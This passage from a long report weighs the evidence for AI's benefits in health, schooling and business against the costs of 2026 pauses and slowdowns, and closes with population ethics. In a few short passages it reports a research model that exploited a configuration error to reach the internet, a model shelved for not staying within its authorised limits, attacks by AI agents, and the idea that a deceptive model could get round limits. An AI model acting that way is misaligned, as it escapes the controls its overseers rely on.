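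Even so, reaching 5% within about three years of ChatGPT's release is much faster than any of the vaccines spread. Free models may help. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people in Africa use the Chinese model DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

### Is invention what the poor lack?

The commenter who raised the distribution objection under the Planned Obsolescence post applied it to food and wealth as well as cures. They expected AI to be used for "marginal life extension for the rich" and bigger houses for the middle classes because, in their view, science cannot change who holds power.

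Rich countries could save people now, without waiting for AI, by spending more on existing drugs. At $40 per person a year, lenacapavir for all 20 million people who need HIV prevention would cost about $800 million a year in drugs. The whole response to HIV in low- and middle-income countries is $4.3 billion a year short of what UNAIDS says it needs. That is a small sum for the governments of rich countries, but international funding fell by 18% in 2025. If rich countries won't pay for drugs that cost $40 a year, they probably won't pay for better ones.

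The history of HIV suggests that invention can help with distribution, which the objection treats as a separate problem. Daily pills that prevent HIV existed long before lenacapavir, but many people at risk didn't take them or soon stopped. Lenacapavir solves part of that problem because it is injected only twice a year. Combined pills made it easier for nurses to treat patients, and combined vaccines let health workers protect a baby against several diseases with one injection. Better inventions can make up for a shortage of doctors, poor storage and irregular visits. AI could help to design more of them, although someone would have to use it to work on the diseases of poor people.

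Advocates of speed can also point to how growth has reduced poverty. More than two billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, by the World Bank's current line, and most of those who have escaped it since live in China and other Asian countries that grew quickly. Foreign aid played little part in their escape. Growth also lets countries pay for their own medicine. Around 60% of HIV funding in low- and middle-income countries now comes from those countries, and that share is growing while foreign funding shrinks.

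In the poorest countries, however, aid has reduced deaths by more than growth alone would suggest. Many of the countries worst hit by AIDS were too poor in 2003 to buy treatment for most of their patients, even at generic prices, and waiting to become rich would have meant millions more deaths. The case for relying on growth is therefore strongest for raising incomes over several decades, and weakest for helping people who will die within a few years unless someone else pays for their treatment.

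AI advice might avoid some of this problem because, once a company has trained a model, answering one more question about a sick child costs a fraction of a cent, whereas vaccinating one more child takes another dose. The World Bank sees promise in what it calls "small AI", models that run on cheap phones with a poor connection and could help farmers identify crop diseases or support health workers in remote areas. People without phones could still benefit if their nearest nurse had one.

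This is the best reason to think that AI might reach the poor faster than medicines did. But advice only saves a child with pneumonia if the clinic has antibiotics, and some families can't afford the bus to hospital even when they have a correct diagnosis. AI advice should do the most good where health workers have the medicines but misjudge who needs them. Researchers have begun to test such advice in clinics in Africa and Asia.

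## Has AI brought net humanitarian gains so far?

AI has brought some measurable gains, but nobody can yet say whether they outweigh the harms. In randomised trials, AI has helped radiologists find more cancers and pupils score higher in tests, and two hospital trials report fewer deaths. The evidence on harm comes mostly from company disclosures, court cases and crime statistics, which are hard to compare with trial results.

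Many of the gains are also intermediate, such as a better-written diagnosis or a scan read faster. They help people only if they lead to something that matters in itself, like surviving an illness or earning more, and often they don't.

### Medical advice in Kenyan clinics

Clinics have a lot of room to give better advice. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. Their randomised trial tested whether a chatbot-style model can help in such places.

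The trial took place in 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of a doctor's work, typed their notes into a computer as usual. For 52 of the 103 officers, OpenAI's GPT-4o also checked the notes and showed a red alert when it classified a decision as wrong or harmful. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and asked experts to judge whose treatment had failed within 14 days.

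Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. These raw rates are a little misleading because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, so some clinics had far more AI consultations than others, and clinics may differ in how sick their patients are. The estimates favoured AI within 14 of the 16 clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per thousand patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so the AI may have helped slightly or not at all.

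The officers' paperwork improved much more clearly. With AI, the odds that experts would approve the recorded treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. But the researchers found no difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that one of Penda's clinical officers says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the AI. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Catching one such defect could matter more than treating dozens of coughs better, but a count of failures within 14 days might not include it. The trial was also far too small to detect an effect on deaths. Only six patients died, so even if AI prevented a fifth of deaths, the expected difference between the groups would be less than one death. Agweyu and colleagues cite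 calculations that detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The model cost four cents per patient, and officers in the AI group prescribed antibiotics worth about 15 cents less. These figures exclude the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI sorted the scans so that only the riskier ones went to two readers, and it marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results for almost 106,000 women.

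Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, which found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.1 without.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused trouble, so finding more isn't always good. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings because they were missed or not yet visible at the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI screening was not much worse, and it did, but it hasn't yet shown that fewer women die.

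Still, the time radiologists save is a real gain, especially for a country with too few of them, if it has the scanners and can treat the cancers it finds.

### Has any study shown fewer deaths?

Yes, including two randomised trials, but neither tested a chatbot. Both used narrow AI that looks for signs of danger in hospital patients.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies in which clinicians used an AI system while treating adults or working through test cases. Four reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomised, so something other than the AI could explain their results. One of the three compared patients whose doctors confirmed an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with patients whose doctors didn't. Doctors who respond quickly to an alert may also give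 better care in other ways.

The fourth study was a randomised trial in Taiwan. An AI model analysed patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, a difference of about one death per 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the model flagged, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

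The second randomised trial, which isn't among the nine, tested CONCERN, a system that tracks how often nurses check on a patient. Nurses tend to do this more often when something seems wrong, even before the usual measurements change. CONCERN turns this pattern into an hourly risk score for the whole care team, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains. The risk of death was about 36% lower in the CONCERN group, a surprisingly large effect for a warning system. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on that number.

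Another AI system for reading ECGs, designed to detect weak pumping of the heart, made no difference in the randomised trial described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*.

| System | Design | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly risk alerts on hospital wards, US | Hospitals adopted it at different times | 16% lower within 30 days |
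| ECG warning of high risk of death, Taiwan | Randomised | 3.6% v 4.3% within 90 days |
| CONCERN, US | Randomised, about 61,000 hospital stays | 36% lower risk |
| ECG test for a weak heart | Randomised | 4.3% v 4.5% within 30 days, no significant difference |

The study of hourly ward alerts estimated that they prevented three deaths per thousand eligible patients. If hospitals used such alerts for ten million similar patients a year and the effect held, they would prevent 30,000 deaths. That would be a large achievement for a piece of software, but it is about 0.05% of the world's 63 million yearly deaths.

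Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found 31 randomised trials of AI in the care of heart disease, with nearly 1.7 million patients. AI improved the main outcome, usually an intermediate one, in 22 trials and had no significant effect in the other nine. By far the largest, a British trial covering 1.55 million people, found no increase in new diagnoses of heart failure when general practices were given AI stethoscopes.

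A few trials measured illness itself. Ong and colleagues pooled trials and found that patients had 26% fewer major events, such as heart attacks, when AI helped doctors interpret heart images, but they rate the certainty of their pooled results as low or very low. In a Nigerian trial of 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers, an AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of finding a dangerous weakness of the heart, so the diagnostic gains extend beyond rich countries.

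### Tutoring

Trials of AI tutoring have found some of the largest gains, though mostly when a teacher was in the room. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in which pairs of pupils practised English with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4. The programme had twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the pupils on task.

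Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, which covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. In English alone they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

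The effect is probably real, but it's hard to attribute to the AI because the other pupils got no extra sessions. The trial therefore compares 18 extra hours of supervised English with none. Only 759 of the 1,328 pupils took the final test: 64% of those offered a place and 50% of the rest. The result stayed positive when the researchers checked how much the missing pupils could distort it.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that added no extra lessons. Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their ordinary maths lessons for eight weeks, while other classes in the same schools carried on as usual. Among the 1,763 pupils in the trial, those in the AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the rest (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but it registered the plan in advance and paid an outside firm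 to write and run the tests.

Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, and De Simone and colleagues make a similar claim of 1.5 to 2 years. These figures are so large partly because pupils in poor countries learn little in a typical year, only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations by Google's figures.

De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year with perfect attendance would produce a gain of 2.2 standard deviations, more than the well-known estimate for one-to-one human tutoring. The longest trial, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), gives this projection little support. It followed pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those who had Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy website, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain from using Khan Academy without AI. Most pupils hardly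 used the tutor. The typical pupil asked it something in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

Pupils left alone with AI may not use it at all. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports on two trials of an AI reading tutor for young children. Nearly half of the children assigned to work independently never opened it, even though their schools had set aside time for it.

AI can also make pupils learn less. De Simone and colleagues cite an experiment in Turkey in which pupils practised maths with GPT-4. Those who had an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

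### Business advice

The evidence on income is thinner. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023, in which half the owners could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, there were 640 owners, in trades from food stalls to car washes, and 80% had never used generative AI.

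On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on, and the more successful owners seem to have chosen better. Subgroup results are less reliable than an overall average, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

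But in the classrooms in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, too, the pupils who started ahead gained most. In Sierra Leone, a pupil who started one standard deviation below the average would be expected to gain only about 0.06 standard deviations, a quarter of the average gain. If this pattern holds more widely, the average gain is a poor guide to what AI does for the people who most need help.

### The harms

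Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford estimated in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. They had good data, from the payroll records of millions of workers, but did not run an experiment, so higher interest rates or earlier overhiring by technology companies could explain part of the fall. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours across 25,000 workers. Both results could be true if companies hire fewer beginners but don't change other workers' pay.

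Estimates of total losses from AI-enabled fraud are poor, though some individual cases are striking. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI that year, but that figure covers all online crime, much of which would have happened without AI.

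OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and talking to a chatbot may have helped some and harmed others. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT. However, a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth, found a clear reduction in symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list. The trial had 210 participants and close human supervision, so it provides little evidence about how general chatbots affect people who confide in them without supervision.

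The human harm from cyberattacks is even harder to measure. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. No criminal intended the attacks by OpenAI's own agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026. Disclosures like these list targets and methods but seldom include what happened to the people whose data or services were affected.

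Wrong medical advice is the only harm the trials measured. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts at Penda's clinics and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4.2% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. A trained officer could check that advice before it reached the patient, but members of the public who use chatbots on their own don't have that protection. In an Oxford experiment, 1,298 people in Britain worked through made-up medical cases. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in about a third, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

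Doctors could also lose skills by relying on AI. Agweyu and colleagues cite a Polish study of colonoscopies by doctors who had become used to AI help. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they began using AI. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop.

### Why nobody can give a net figure

Researchers can estimate AI's net effect within a single trial because they can compare similar patients treated with and without it over the same weeks. In Penda's trial, the AI cost four cents per patient, saved a little on antibiotics, and made no clear difference to whether treatment failed. We can't measure AI's net effect on the whole world this way, because we have no similar world without AI for comparison.

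A net figure would have to combine gains such as a higher maths score in Port Loko and a death averted in a Taiwanese hospital with harms such as a graduate in Ohio being unable to find a first job. Economists could measure deaths and illness in QALYs, or health-weighted years of life, and convert money and schooling into the same unit at some exchange rate. But the choice of exchange rate would largely decide the answer. Even a favourable total would not compensate the graduate, because the gains went to other people.

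The standards of proof also differ for benefits and harms, which biases the comparison. Companies and researchers run trials to test whether a product helps, but no ethics committee would approve a trial that randomly assigned people to be defrauded. A count limited to what trials have proved therefore leaves out most harms. If plausible anecdotes count too, the total includes the Kenyan infant and the millions of people who have found a chatbot useful for a question they could not afford to ask a lawyer or a doctor.

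A net figure for AI as a whole would also be too broad, because it would credit chatbots with lives that other software saved. The systems with the best evidence of reducing deaths are narrow ones that only estimate risk from an ECG or a nurse's records. Most of the harms, including fraud, come from general-purpose models, whose proven gains are mainly in test scores.

Some hospital AI systems probably save lives, and supervised AI lessons can probably raise test scores in schools that are short of good teaching. No study has shown an effect large enough to be visible in a country's death rate. The only trial of AI's effect on income in a poor country suggests no average gain and possibly a loss for those already struggling. This evidence is not enough to establish either that AI has already been a great humanitarian success or that it has done more harm than good.

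### From today's record to tomorrow's

Amodei and others who expect AI to cure most diseases are talking about systems that would do the research themselves. A trial of whether GPT-4o improves a clinical officer's notes had a null result, which is about what one would expect whether or not such systems later transform medicine.

Modest results so far are only weak evidence that advanced AI won't cut death rates dramatically. Suppose someone thinks a dramatic cut is as likely as not. Suppose also that modest results in 2026 had a 90% chance of occurring if advanced AI will bring that cut, and a 95% chance if it won't. After seeing the modest results, that person should lower the chance of a dramatic cut from 50% to about 49%. Promising results call for the same caution. CONCERN may prevent deaths by drawing attention to patients whom nurses are already worried about, but that is no evidence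 that AI can reverse ageing. Today's modest harms also don't show that far stronger systems would be safe.

The models in the trials are also old. The Kenyan businesses used GPT-4 in 2023, and Penda's officers used a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their own result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. But it isn't obvious that newer models would have done much better. The pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3, both far stronger than GPT-4, and gained about as much in maths as the Nigerian pupils had gained in English. This is only weak evidence, because the subjects, lessons and comparison groups differed.

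Today's record does help test the premise that AI's benefits would reach people quickly. Pupils in Tennessee had Khanmigo free and already on their screens, and they mostly ignored it. At Penda, officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, and the expert panel thought their response to the alerts was justified in just 28% of cases. A more capable model could give better advice, but most of the benefit could still be lost if people didn't act on it. People might also trust such a model more, or it might do more of the work itself, but no trial has yet tested a system capable enough to find out.

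## What would a slowdown actually hold back?

A slowdown holds back only the benefits that require stronger AI than we have now, and only for as long as it postpones that AI. In the worked example of the death toll, each year of delay led to about 30 million deaths. At that rate, each of the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 would lead to a few million deaths at most, and a permanent ban would lead to about three billion. The toll also depends on how much of the medical benefit could come from narrow AI, which most proposals for a slowdown would not restrict.

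### Pauses of days or weeks

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that this lasted two weeks and that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. The large run went ahead on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that in September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

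OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

Anthropic's measures were similar in scale. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company later moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that the current Claude models stayed available. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models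 to improve safety*.

A pause at one company probably delays advanced AI by less than the length of the pause, because competitors keep working. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But a company can lose much of its lead in six weeks without making patients wait six weeks longer for a cure.

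Holding back a release may not delay advanced AI, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. In that case, the public loses only some weeks or months of access to that model.

Anthropic has also promised to limit its own use of new models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach the level he fears, which he considers optimistic, and six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. However, the rule covers only research on AI capabilities, so a biologist could use the new model from the first day if Anthropic gave them access. A slowdown of this kind targets the use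 of AI to make AI more capable, which is the process Amodei fears most, and affects medicine only by delaying later models.

### A lower pace

Amodei's "extra year or two" is a much longer delay than any of these pauses, but it doesn't require anyone to stop. Two years at half the normal speed would produce one year's progress, so advanced AI would arrive a year late. If advanced AI were three years away and progress ran at two thirds of its normal speed throughout, it would arrive 18 months late.

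Nobody could set the length of such a delay in advance, because Amodei wants to link the pace to evidence of safety. Under one version, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a certain capability level could not advance further or go into use until its developer had shown that it had specific safety properties. This checkpoint would cause only a short delay if the evidence came easily, but would work like a ban if the evidence never came.

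How much a slowdown would delay cures also depends on the baseline. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Holding progress to its 2025 speed would therefore count as a delay, even though cures would arrive no later than someone in 2025 would have expected from the trend. The choice of baseline doesn't change how many people would die in the meantime, but it may explain why supporters of a slowdown can think it would do little harm while opponents think it would do a great deal.

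Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doesn't think a slowdown of a year or two is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. If he is right about the time needed, an adequate slowdown would result in several times as many deaths as the one Amodei requests.

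### A halt or a ban

AI would probably still improve if companies stopped training stronger models but kept the existing ones running. Programmers would find better ways to use the models, and researchers would find training methods that get more from the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods added the equivalent of another threefold increase each year. If a rule froze the size of training runs and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow to about 42% of its former speed, so AI that had been five years away would take about 12. The freeze might also slow the improvement in methods, because researchers need computing power to test new ones.

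A ban on superintelligence alone could hold back less than a halt, depending on where lawmakers drew the line. Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade requires AI that can do the work of excellent scientists, but not obviously AI far beyond any human. If a ban allowed AI at the level of excellent scientists and forbade only more capable systems, most of the cures in his forecast could still arrive, though Bostrom's lifespans of more than a thousand years would be much less likely. But AI able to do the research of skilled humans could also do AI research, so a government that permitted it would have to prevent people from using it to build superintelligence.

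Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a proposal less absolute than a ban: industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would loosen as safeguards improved and human capabilities grew. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. The toll of such limits would depend on when and how far they loosened. Hanson's worry about long-lasting rules applies here, since somebody would have to decide that the safeguards were good enough.

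In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Amodei's answer would separate his worry about authoritarian states from his belief that delay itself does too much harm. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would oppose even that pause.

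The table applies the worked example to delays of different lengths, assuming advanced AI arrives later by the full length of each delay.

| Slowdown | Delay to advanced AI | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.9 million |
| Anthropic's later training run | 6 weeks | 3.5 million |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 30–60 million |
| Frozen size of training runs, with advanced AI 5 years away | 7 years | about 200 million |
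| A long halt | 10 years | about 290 million |
| A permanent ban on advanced AI | No end | about 3 billion |

The death toll of a permanent ban is finite only because the example assumes that ordinary progress reduces preventable deaths by 1% a year. Without that progress, the toll would grow without limit.

### The case for narrow AI

Many people who want to stop the race to superintelligence don't want to stop medical AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, proposes a way to separate the two in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to keep companies from combining all three, and would encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of them. He argues that such tools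 could give people almost everything they want from AI.

The obvious example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers need the shape to see where a drug might attach, and working it out in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's free database has more than 200 million predicted structures, and over three million researchers have used it. Matthew Higgins's group at Oxford had long tried to work out the shape of a malaria protein that a vaccine could target, and succeeded by combining a prediction with laboratory data. Other researchers used AlphaFold to find a protein that helps sperm bind to eggs, then confirmed its role in animals.

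Training AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, took less than two weeks on 128 processor cores, so a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not have affected it.

AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, takes a stretch of up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one letter would affect the activity of nearby genes. The human genome has about three billion positions, each with three possible single-letter changes, so laboratories can't test all nine billion or so. According to a column on the conservative website Townhall that opposes slowing down medical AI, Google released a free AlphaGenome tool for academic researchers in September 2026. To check the model, its developers tested it on mutations from patients with a type of leukaemia, and it reproduced an already known mechanism by which the mutations switch on a cancer gene.

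Tools like AlphaGenome could help researchers choose better drug targets. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel and colleagues found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. If AlphaGenome helps researchers find more such links, fewer drugs should fail in trials.

Still, it's hard to point to a widely used medicine that exists because of AlphaFold. This is hardly surprising five years after its release, since drug trials take so long, but it means the evidence that narrow AI helps is mostly of better research, not fewer deaths. The trials that did report fewer deaths used a different kind of narrow AI, which warned hospital staff about patients in danger.

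### Barnett's reply

Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. As in his MRI example, a discovery helps patients only when other industries can put it to use. An AI that could do most office and engineering work could help design factories, negotiate with suppliers, recruit patients and keep vaccines cold on their way to villages, none of which AlphaFold can do. It would also raise incomes, which improves health.

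He adds that people fear general agents because of the same abilities that would make them useful. An agent that can plan for months, use any software and solve unfamiliar problems could run a drug company or a cyberattack. On this view, removing those abilities to make the agent safe would also eliminate most of its value.

The argument about industries seems right for medicine, but it is a weaker case for general AI than Barnett suggests, because a general agent on a computer can't remove every obstacle either.

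General agents have the clearest advantage in the desk work between discovery and treatment, such as planning trials, preparing applications to regulators and engineering cheaper production. Having an agent design a trial doesn't change how long patients' bodies take to respond to the drug, and somebody still has to build the factory.

A model's usefulness can be partly separated from its danger. Anthropic's 14-day rule keeps a new model away from AI research while leaving it free for other work. Companies can also withhold internet access or have a person approve each step of an experiment. Such limits make a model slower and less convenient, and a determined user or a deceptive model might get round them. But a scientist who had to approve each step would lose far less than one who had no model.

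The death toll from delaying general AI depends on how much of its benefit narrow AI could deliver on the same schedule. If narrow AI could deliver half, each year of delay in the worked example would lead to 15 million deaths instead of 30 million. If it could deliver nine tenths, the toll would be 3 million, and if only a tenth, 27 million. Nobody has measured this share, but Aguirre's position depends on it being high and Barnett's on it being low.

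The use of general models in biology in 2026 offers a weak test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After more than 30,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. AlphaFold could not have done this, and cheaper production is the sort of benefit Barnett has in mind. But people chose the problem, and a narrow program for optimising experiments might have found many of the same savings.

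Townhall also mentions a case study of antibiotic discovery that OpenAI published in September, and the biology laboratories that Anthropic set up days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The case study shows that scientists find general models useful, but narrow AI can discover antibiotics too. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a narrow model on about 2,300 molecules and used it to find halicin, which killed dangerous bacteria in mice. Doctors still can't prescribe halicin, so finding the molecule was evidently not the only obstacle. That supports Barnett's point about the rest of the economy, but it doesn't yet support his confidence that general agents will solve the problem.

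### Benefits still unused in existing models

Hospitals, schools and companies have used only part of what existing AI can do. Townhall cites an estimate, from a 2023 National Bureau of Economic Research paper, that wider use of AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in American health care. The estimate covers only technology that existed at the time, so savings on that scale should not require further progress in AI. But it measures money rather than lives, and it assumes that hospitals would change how they work.

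The number of approved products is also a poor measure of use. American regulators had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026, according to Townhall. But a hospital may rarely switch on a device it owns, or staff may ignore its advice, as they often did at Penda's clinics. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei himself predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years but thought it would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five, because the technology takes time to spread.

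A long halt could speed up this adoption. Clinical trials often take longer than a model stays current, so by the time hospitals see the results, the tested model is out of date. If models changed less often, researchers could finish testing one while people were still using it, and hospitals would have less reason to wait for the next. Companies that couldn't compete by building stronger models might compete by making existing ones easier to use. Venkatesh Rao's slogan "smooth AI is fast AI", from *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), expresses a similar hope.

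Companies could also use computing power freed from training to serve more users, though some of it would go to safety instead. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models needs 20% more computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

There are also good reasons to think that a halt would slow adoption. Stronger models often work with less help from their users, which matters most in a clinic with few trained staff. New generations of models tend to make older capabilities cheaper. If investors left, as wolajacy predicts, companies might have less money to adapt their models for hospitals or to offer free versions in poor countries. Townhall's column warns that alarm about frontier AI could make patients and doctors distrust medical tools that have little to do with it.

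The pauses of 2026 can't settle this question because they were too short to have a noticeable effect on hospitals. The companies also didn't use them to spread existing models. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment, security and related projects, which was the purpose of its delay.

Even a large gain in adoption would offset only a small part of the toll in the worked example. Suppose a halt led people to use existing AI well enough to prevent a tenth of the 3 to 8 million yearly deaths that cheap existing remedies could prevent. That would save 300,000 to 800,000 lives a year, or 1 to 3% of the 30 million deaths from each year of delay. With the most pessimistic inputs, the toll falls to 5.5 million and the same gain would offset 5 to 15% of it. These lives would be saved during the halt itself. Many would be those of young children, so the offset would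 be larger in life-years, unless advanced AI also extended the lives of old people by decades.

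## Do only people alive today count, or future people too?

Philosophers disagree about whether to count future people, and the answer changes how much a delay must reduce extinction risk to be justified. If future people count, a much smaller reduction can be enough, because extinction would also prevent every later life.

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, who in this debate are usually those alive today. On an *impersonal view*, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including people who will exist only if we choose one policy over another. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 models and leaves the impersonal one for later work, so his results don't determine what someone who also cares about future generations should do.

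### Two policies, two rankings

A hypothetical world of 100 people can build advanced AI now or in ten years. The AI will end death from disease and ageing if it is safe, and kill everyone if it isn't. Waiting halves the risk, but ten people die in the meantime. If humanity survives, 1,000 more people will live later.

| | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths while waiting | 0 | 10 |
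| Chance that AI kills everyone | 10% | 5% |
| Expected survivors among today's 100 people | 90 | 85.5 |
| Expected number of future people | 900 | 950 |
| Both groups together | 990 | 1,035.5 |

Building the AI now is better if only the 100 people alive today count, but waiting is better if the 1,000 people who would follow also count. Waiting becomes better once more than 90 people would follow, which is less than one new generation. The impersonal view can therefore favor waiting even if the number of future people is not enormous.

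The two views can also agree. If only five people died during the wait, an average of 90.25 of today's people would survive, so waiting would be better for them too.

### Who can an outcome be bad for?

The philosopher Derek Parfit summed up the person-affecting intuition as the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out a version in which an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person.

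Philosophers disagree about who that someone can be. The narrowest version counts only people who are alive when we choose. A slightly wider one adds people who will be born whatever we choose. One could also count everyone who will actually exist, but that group depends on the choice we are trying to make. The interests of the 1,000 count if the 100 people wait and the 1,000 are born, but not if AI kills everyone first.

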